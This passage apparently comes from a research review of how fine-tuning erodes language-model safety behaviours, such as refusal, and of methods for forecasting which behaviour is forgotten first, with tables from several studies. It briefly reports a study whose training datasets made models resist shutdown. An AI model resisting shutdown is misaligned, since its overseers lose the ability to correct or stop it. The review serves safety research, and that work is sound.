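where KL is the total over the whole answer. If KL is 0.02 on harmful requests and 0.18 on unanswerable questions, refusal can lose at most 10 points and admitting ignorance at most 30. But these are only upper limits, so refusal could still lose more. The same paper notes that limiting KL on the new task protects an old one only if their data are similar enough. Maths problems are very different from harmful requests, so a small KL on maths guarantees little about refusal.

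Measuring KL divergence separately for each behaviour also requires the fine-tuned model. *CFA* (2026) develops separate limits for different abilities, but these also need to be checked after training. Two abilities with the same curvature in the original model can degrade by different amounts once the weights have moved far enough.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives harmful-answer rates.

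| Model | Before | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.20% | 75.40% | 2.40% | 71.20% | 44.80% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.70% | 24.50% | 74.80% | 58.80% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.60% | 11.00% | 67.60% | 31.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.27% | 63.60% | 4.50% | 57.88% | 9.09% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.40% | 0.10% | 69.39% | 21.21% |
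| Qwen, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.50% | 2.50% | 57.58% | 16.67% |

LoRA did much less damage in every row, but its advantage shrank with more data, especially in Llama. Guo and colleagues conclude that LoRA prevents the early collapse of refusal but not the damage that accumulates later.

LoRA also had a learning rate four times higher, and its larger batch size meant it made fewer updates, only about 20 with 100 examples. LoRA's correction starts at zero, so the 100-example runs may have preserved refusal partly because the models had learned very little. Guo and colleagues don't report how well either method learned to follow the Alpaca examples, which would be needed for a fair comparison.

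Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also severely damaged the model's general abilities. The standard Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.64% to 27.97%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, it fell only to 65.30%. A better learning rate might have made full fine-tuning much less damaging.

LoRA does not always protect refusal, as Springer and colleagues' results for a small Qwen model showed.

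### Learning rate and other settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage usually blamed on fine-tuning. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly, better settings reduced the harmful-answer rate from 15.96% to 4.62%, and its instruction-following score rose slightly.

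They also tested LoRA and a method that keeps a running average of the weights during training, starting from the original model. The results cover several behaviours.

| Test (%) | Ordinary settings | Best settings | LoRA | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 15.96 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 2.50 |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks | 57.50 | 48.85 | 44.40 | 37.25 |
| Toxic text | 5.66 | 6.37 | 5.66 | 3.07 |
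| Truthfulness (higher is better) | 32.58 | 37.22 | 42.78 | 49.35 |
| Performance on harmless prompts (higher is better) | 80.48 | 74.76 | 73.33 | 80.00 |

The best settings greatly reduced harmful answers, but toxic text rose slightly, by less than a point. In Qwen and Phi models, better settings improved both. Performance on harmless prompts fell in all three models, so some of the safety improvement may come from the models refusing more often in general. Averaging the weights largely avoided this problem in Llama.

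We can't tell from these figures which safety behaviours were forgotten first, because they don't include the original model for comparison. Fine-tuning might not have affected toxicity, in which case there was no damage for better settings to undo.

Gentler training settings can also reduce how much the model learns. Chen and colleagues found that SFT with a lower learning rate caused less forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after five times as many passes over the data. Experiments that fine-tune an aligned model on general instructions, which it can already follow, may understate this trade-off for new skills.

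### Which choices could change the order?

Under the curvature formula, moving the weights further in the same direction multiplies every behaviour's loss by the same factor, so the order of the behaviours by loss stays the same, but moving them in a different direction can change it. The learning rate and the amount of training should therefore mainly affect how much is lost, while the content of the new data should also affect which behaviour loses most. This holds only for small changes to the weights, and in practice a different learning rate can also change the direction.

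The evidence that data can change the order is fairly strong, from the reversal between BBQ and ToxiGenQA to the loss of discretion that Goel and colleagues saw after some tasks but not others. Selecting examples from within a dataset can also affect behaviours unequally. Bach and colleagues compared examples with the smallest gradients against those near the median, with these results:

| Model | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Gain in truthfulness (points) |
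|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The smallest gradients helped truthfulness more than refusal in both Qwen models, but helped refusal slightly more in Llama. These are differences between two fine-tuned models, so they don't show which behaviour had weakened more since alignment training.

There is much less evidence about how the training method affects the order in which safety behaviours are forgotten. RLVR and LoRA often reduce the total loss of safety behaviours, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ranked the same set of behaviours before and after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move, so it could plausibly change the order of forgetting as well as the amount. A developer who switches between LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore find that a different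 behaviour is forgotten first.

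## How well can forgetting be forecast before it happens?

Researchers have methods for predicting which old answers a language model will lose when it learns something new. Nearly all of these methods concern ordinary facts and tasks, where they work moderately well. The simplest ones assume that how easily an old answer is forgotten doesn't depend on what the model learns next, and that assumption fails badly on the safety behaviours that Ung and colleagues measured.

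### Which examples will one correction spoil?

*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) studied a very small kind of fine-tuning, in which a model learns the right answer to one question it got wrong. The study used three models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters and retested the model after each correction on 3,600 examples from its earlier training. Typically, the model now got wrong between 1% and 10% of the examples it had answered correctly before. These errors were hard to predict by reading the examples. In one case, correcting a question about public relations made a model misjudge whether two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

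Calculus gives a partial explanation. A training step of size η on example i changes the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇Lᵢ

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss. If the step is small, the loss on another example j changes by

ΔLⱼ ≈ ∇Lⱼ · Δθ = −η (∇Lⱼ · ∇Lᵢ)

The effect on j is therefore proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Learning i improves j when the gradients point in similar directions and makes it worse when they point in opposite directions.

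As the two-weight model of refusal showed, comparing gradients in this way predicts no change for an old example that the model has learned perfectly. Jin and Ren avoid the problem by tracking the model's output scores instead. With one score f per example, the formula becomes

Δfⱼ ≈ (∇fⱼ · ∇fᵢ) / (∇fᵢ · ∇fᵢ) × Δfᵢ

so the old example's score moves by a fixed share of the new example's. In the two-weight model this share is 1, which is why the refusal scores of harmless and harmful requests fell by the same amount.

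A real language model has tens of thousands of output scores for each token, and calculating the exact shares takes too much computation when all the weights can change. Jin and Ren tested methods that need less computation. One uses the formula as if only the output layer were learning. Another leaves out the new example and predicts that the model will forget the same things it often forgot after earlier corrections. The most accurate method trains a small model to estimate how similar two examples are, and combines this estimate with how often forgetting happened in the past.

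The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted losses that happened with the share of actual losses that the method predicted. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | BART0, output layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 (780M), output layer trained | FLAN-T5 (780M), LoRA | FLAN-T5 (780M), all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 62.96 | 55.75 | 59.95 | 43.93 | 48.43 |
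| Output-layer formula | 69.57 | 43.26 | 68.37 | 19.54 | 12.74 |
| Learned similarity and past frequency | 79.32 | 67.19 | 67.81 | 48.66 | 51.51 |

The formula does well when only the output layer is trained and poorly when other weights change too. Forecasts based on how often each example was forgotten in the past are hard to beat, particularly in FLAN-T5, although they do not depend on what the model is learning. On types of task that the forecaster had not seen, learned similarity alone scored 34.85 in BART0, past frequency scored 46.24 and the combination scored 50.12. Knowledge of which examples are fragile in general accounted for most of what carried over to new tasks.

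Even imperfect forecasts were useful for choosing which examples to replay. Without replay, BART0 lost 9.3% of its accuracy on the old examples after a long series of corrections. Replaying random examples during the corrections cut the loss to 5.8%, and replaying the examples the best forecasting method flagged cut it to 1.6%.

### Filling the gaps in a table

*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extended the work from single corrections to whole tasks. Jin and Ren recorded their results in a table where each entry zᵢⱼ is the rise in loss on old example j after training on new task i. For the OLMo models, the table covered 85 tasks and about 140,000 passages of pretraining text.

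An additive model describes such a table with one number per row and one per column:

zᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ + bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much damage the task does in general, and bⱼ is how fragile the example is. Matrix factorisation multiplies the numbers instead, and can add several products together:

zᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ + cᵢdⱼ + eᵢfⱼ + …

With only one product, every task causes the same pattern of damage at a different strength. Further products let the pattern vary between tasks, so a task can be especially harmful to some examples. In OLMo, one product accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting, and three accounted for at least 69%. In a comparison over 19 tasks, three products accounted for more than 88% in the older Pythia and MPT models but about 65% in the newer OLMo 2. Forgetting may therefore be harder to summarise in more capable models.

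These methods need a few entries from a new task's row to forecast the others. Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 random old examples, either after training on the new task or a few steps into it, and predicted the rest. They also tried a nearest-neighbour method that finds earlier tasks with similar effects on the same 30 examples and averages their rows. Because all three methods need these measurements, none can make a forecast before training starts.

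| Model and type of new task | Measure | Additive | Nearest neighbours | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, familiar | Error | 7.40 | 7.33 | 7.14 |
| OLMo-7B, unfamiliar | Error | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.76 |
| MPT-7B, familiar | Error | 13.33 | 12.80 | 10.41 |
| MPT-7B, unfamiliar | Error | 10.02 | 7.71 | 7.03 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, familiar | F1 | 55.81 | 56.87 | 58.16 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, unfamiliar | F1 | 43.57 | 44.11 | 42.91 |

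Random guessing would give an F1 of 6.4, so all three methods have predictive power. In the OLMo models, the additive model does nearly as well as the others. In MPT, matrix factorisation reduces the error by 22% to 30%, which shows that interactions between tasks and examples can matter even for ordinary text.

Gradient similarity barely predicted forgetting in the same study. Across tasks and examples in OLMo-1B, the dot product of the gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with actual forgetting, and measures of textual similarity did no better. This doesn't contradict the derivation, which describes only one small step, but it means that a single comparison at the start is a poor forecast of a whole run.

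### The additive model on safety behaviours

The results of Ung and colleagues form a small table of the same kind, with forgetting measured in points. Suppose we hide the entry for forgetting on BBQ after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and try to predict it from the other eight.

| New task | ToxiGenQA | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.87 | 43.45 | 3.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | 46.85 | 0.84 |
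| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | ? | 4.36 |

With one gap in a table of this shape, the least-squares additive prediction takes three steps:

1. BBQ's average loss after the other two tasks is (43.45 + 46.85)/2 = 45.15.
2. On the other two behaviours, CommonsenseQA 2.0 caused an average loss of (38.05 + 4.36)/2 = 21.21, compared with (6.87 + 3.21 + 3.98 + 0.84)/4 = 3.73 for ARC and CommonsenseQA. It therefore seems to do 17.48 points more damage.
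3. The prediction is 45.15 + 17.48 = 62.63 points.

The true figure is 13.52, so the prediction is wrong by 49 points. Guessing the average of the other two losses in the row, 21.21, would have been much closer.

Forecasting by multiplication does even worse. ToxiGenQA lost about seven times as much after CommonsenseQA 2.0 as it did on average after the other tasks. Applying that ratio to BBQ's average loss gives a forecast loss of 317 points, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

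An additive model also can't predict when the order of the behaviours will change. For each task, it adds the same amount to every behaviour, so it ranks them identically after every task. Here it ranks BBQ first, but ToxiGenQA is actually first. A fixed fragility score for each behaviour fails in the same way whenever the loss depends on the combination of task and behaviour.

Nearest neighbours might have succeeded if the table had included another task with two possible answers. ToxiGenQA's heavy loss would have shown that the two tasks were similar, and the forecaster could have copied BBQ's loss from the one in the table. A useful table for safety behaviours would therefore need several tasks of each relevant type, such as two-choice questions, open conversation, and data in which every question has an answer.

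Gap-filling is also less useful here. Measuring 30 entries to predict 140,000 saves much work, but a developer with 15 safety behaviours and a fine-tuned model can test all 15. A safety forecast is most useful before training, when the developer can still use it to choose data or decide which behaviours to protect.

### Forecasts from the new data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to make such a forecast without changing any weights. They ran the new training examples through the original model and averaged its activations. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, to imitate fine-tuning with little compute. The table shows harmful-answer rates for Qwen3-14B, whose initial rate was 40.75%.

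| New data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that include safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly forecast a rise in all four cases, but its average error was 4.0 points, hardly better than the 4.2 points from predicting no change. It also ranked the datasets badly, with a Kendall's tau of −0.33. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so these were not blind forecasts. In a separate test of the model's preferences, the method predicted that one dataset would raise the share of answers naming New York as a favourite place from 75.8% to 83.0%, but fine-tuning cut the share to 3.4%.

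Another approach is to show the data to people or language models and ask them to predict its effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that gave a model one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or sounding distressed. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. They showed 64 of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose a behaviour that each would cause. The participants were right 63% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 50% because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%.

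A simple baseline makes both results less impressive. About 67% of the datasets caused resistance to shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause in 57% of cases, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". Ye and colleagues searched for surprising datasets, so the effects of ordinary ones may be easier to predict. Their study also concerns behaviours that appear during fine-tuning, not the order in which existing ones are forgotten.

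Other methods rank training examples instead of behaviours. In DataShield, Zhang and colleagues calculate risk scores for the examples before fine-tuning and reuse them for other models without looking inside those models. Removing risky examples lowered harmful-answer rates in both Phi-3 and Qwen3. This helps prevent damage but doesn't predict whether refusal or honesty will fail first.

### Early warning during training

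If a forecast made before training is too unreliable, a developer can look for warning signs during training. A small exploratory experiment from August 2026 illustrates what these signs might and might not reveal. Its author used a toy transformer, a tiny version of the type of network behind language models. The author taught it an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour, then trained it on an unrelated task with three random seeds.

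The ordinary skill fell below 90% accuracy within 20 steps. Refusal lasted longer, collapsing at step 210, 300 or 2,000 depending on the run. But the refusal margin, the gap between the model's scores for refusing and for complying, declined smoothly in every run, starting at about 10 and halving every 40 to 150 steps.

A developer can see refusal weakening smoothly and still be unable to predict when it will collapse. Suppose the margin starts at 10 and halves every 100 steps. It reaches 0.5 at about step 430 and 0.25 at about step 530, by which point small random fluctuations determine when refusal first fails.

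The author also built an alarm based on activations and gradients. It went off at step 60 in each run, before refusal collapsed but after the ordinary skill had been lost. When the new task was changed, the alarm went off in all three runs, but refusal collapsed in only one. The author noticed the margin's smoothness only after the experiment, and refusal may have been more robust in the toy model than in real models. Guo and colleagues found the opposite order in Llama, where refusal declined much more than science knowledge.

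Warnings may also have to come very early. According to *FOREVER* (2026), a small Qwen model's loss on old tasks rose about seven times as fast per step early in training as later. Testing after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on would therefore be more informative than testing at equal intervals.

*TuneAhead* (2026) uses a short trial run to forecast the results of a full fine-tune, and treats an early drop on an unrelated task as a sign of later forgetting. Developers could measure early drops for each safety behaviour separately. But Elcock and colleagues saw some behaviours drop early and then partly recover, so the order of forgetting in a trial run may differ from the final order.

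The total amount of internal change, or drift, is a less promising signal. In a *Safety Anchor* (2026) stress test, a model regained harmful capabilities while its representations moved less than in ordinary benign fine-tuning, so low drift doesn't guarantee safety. Like KL divergence on the new task, total drift is also a single number for the whole model, so it can't rank behaviours. Hossain and colleagues describe the severity of safety loss as "predicted by geometry", but their evidence comes from three guard models measured after fine-tuning. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure with no predictive value would rank them correctly one time in six.

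### What would a fair test look like?

The best template for forecasting forgetting comes from research on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. They withheld all results for one steered behaviour at a time and predicted its side effects from the unsteered model. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

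| Method | Correlation across the three models |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the steering directions | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Their forecast | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Copying the results of the most similar behaviour already tested | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement with other prompts | 0.83 to 0.91 |

Ong and colleagues' forecast beat the usual similarity check, but experience with a similar behaviour was a better guide than either. The last row shows how much of the pattern is reproducible, and so how much forecasts could still improve. They also found that a behaviour's average sensitivity was the best guide to where the largest side effects would occur, while their method was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker.

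A comparable test for fine-tuning would measure many safety behaviours after many tasks in several families of models. It should follow these rules:

- **Fix the forecast first.** Researchers should publish each predictor, with its settings, before they see any test results.
- **Hold out whole tasks and model families.** If researchers hide only scattered entries, a forecaster can predict BBQ's loss after CommonsenseQA by copying its loss after ARC. Su and Zhang show why new runs matter. They designed a screen for deciding when to trust a simplified bound on forgetting. It had no failures in 41 earlier conditions, but it failed in 5 of 31 new ones.
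- **Separate the predictor from the outcome.** In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, an image's loss early in one run had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.43 with how quickly a network forgot it in a run with a different seed. Using two runs prevents one run's random quirks from creating the correlation.
- **Score the order.** Kendall's tau should come with a separate record of whether the forecast named the right behaviour as first to go. With ten behaviours, a random order reaches a tau of 0.47 less than one time in 20.
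- **Include harmless runs.** Some fine-tunes should cause little or no loss, to show how often the method raises a false alarm.
- **Measure the limit.** Repeating each fine-tune with new seeds shows how well one run's order predicts another's. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores changed with the seed and other minor choices, so even a perfect method could not reach a tau of 1 every time.

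The forecast should also beat simple baselines that rank behaviours by their starting scores, by the order in which they were forgotten in one earlier run, or by their average order over all earlier tasks. If the pretrained model is available, another baseline could rank behaviours by how improbable the desired responses are under that model, since Feng and colleagues found that a model forgot unfamiliar examples more.

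In Ung and colleagues' table, the order of forgetting after fine-tuning on ARC is BBQ, ToxiGenQA, SaFeRDialogues. Used as a forecast for CommonsenseQA, this order is exactly right (tau = 1). For CommonsenseQA 2.0, tau falls to 0.33 and the forecast is wrong about which behaviour is forgotten first. A rule that the first behaviour forgotten is the one whose answer format is most similar to the fine-tuning task's would be right for all three tasks. But that rule comes from the same table, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

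No published study seems to have run this test on safety behaviours. Training specialised models to predict the effects of training data is a related aim, and Ye and colleagues cite *Alignment forecasting*, a September 2026 post by Chen, Lee, Sucholutsky and Korbak, as an example. The closest evidence on the order of forgetting is Ung and colleagues' comparison, which covers social groups rather than kinds of safety behaviour. Elcock and colleagues' results for 15 behaviours could support a first attempt. Their two new tasks are enough to test whether an order carries over but too few to learn how tasks and behaviours interact.
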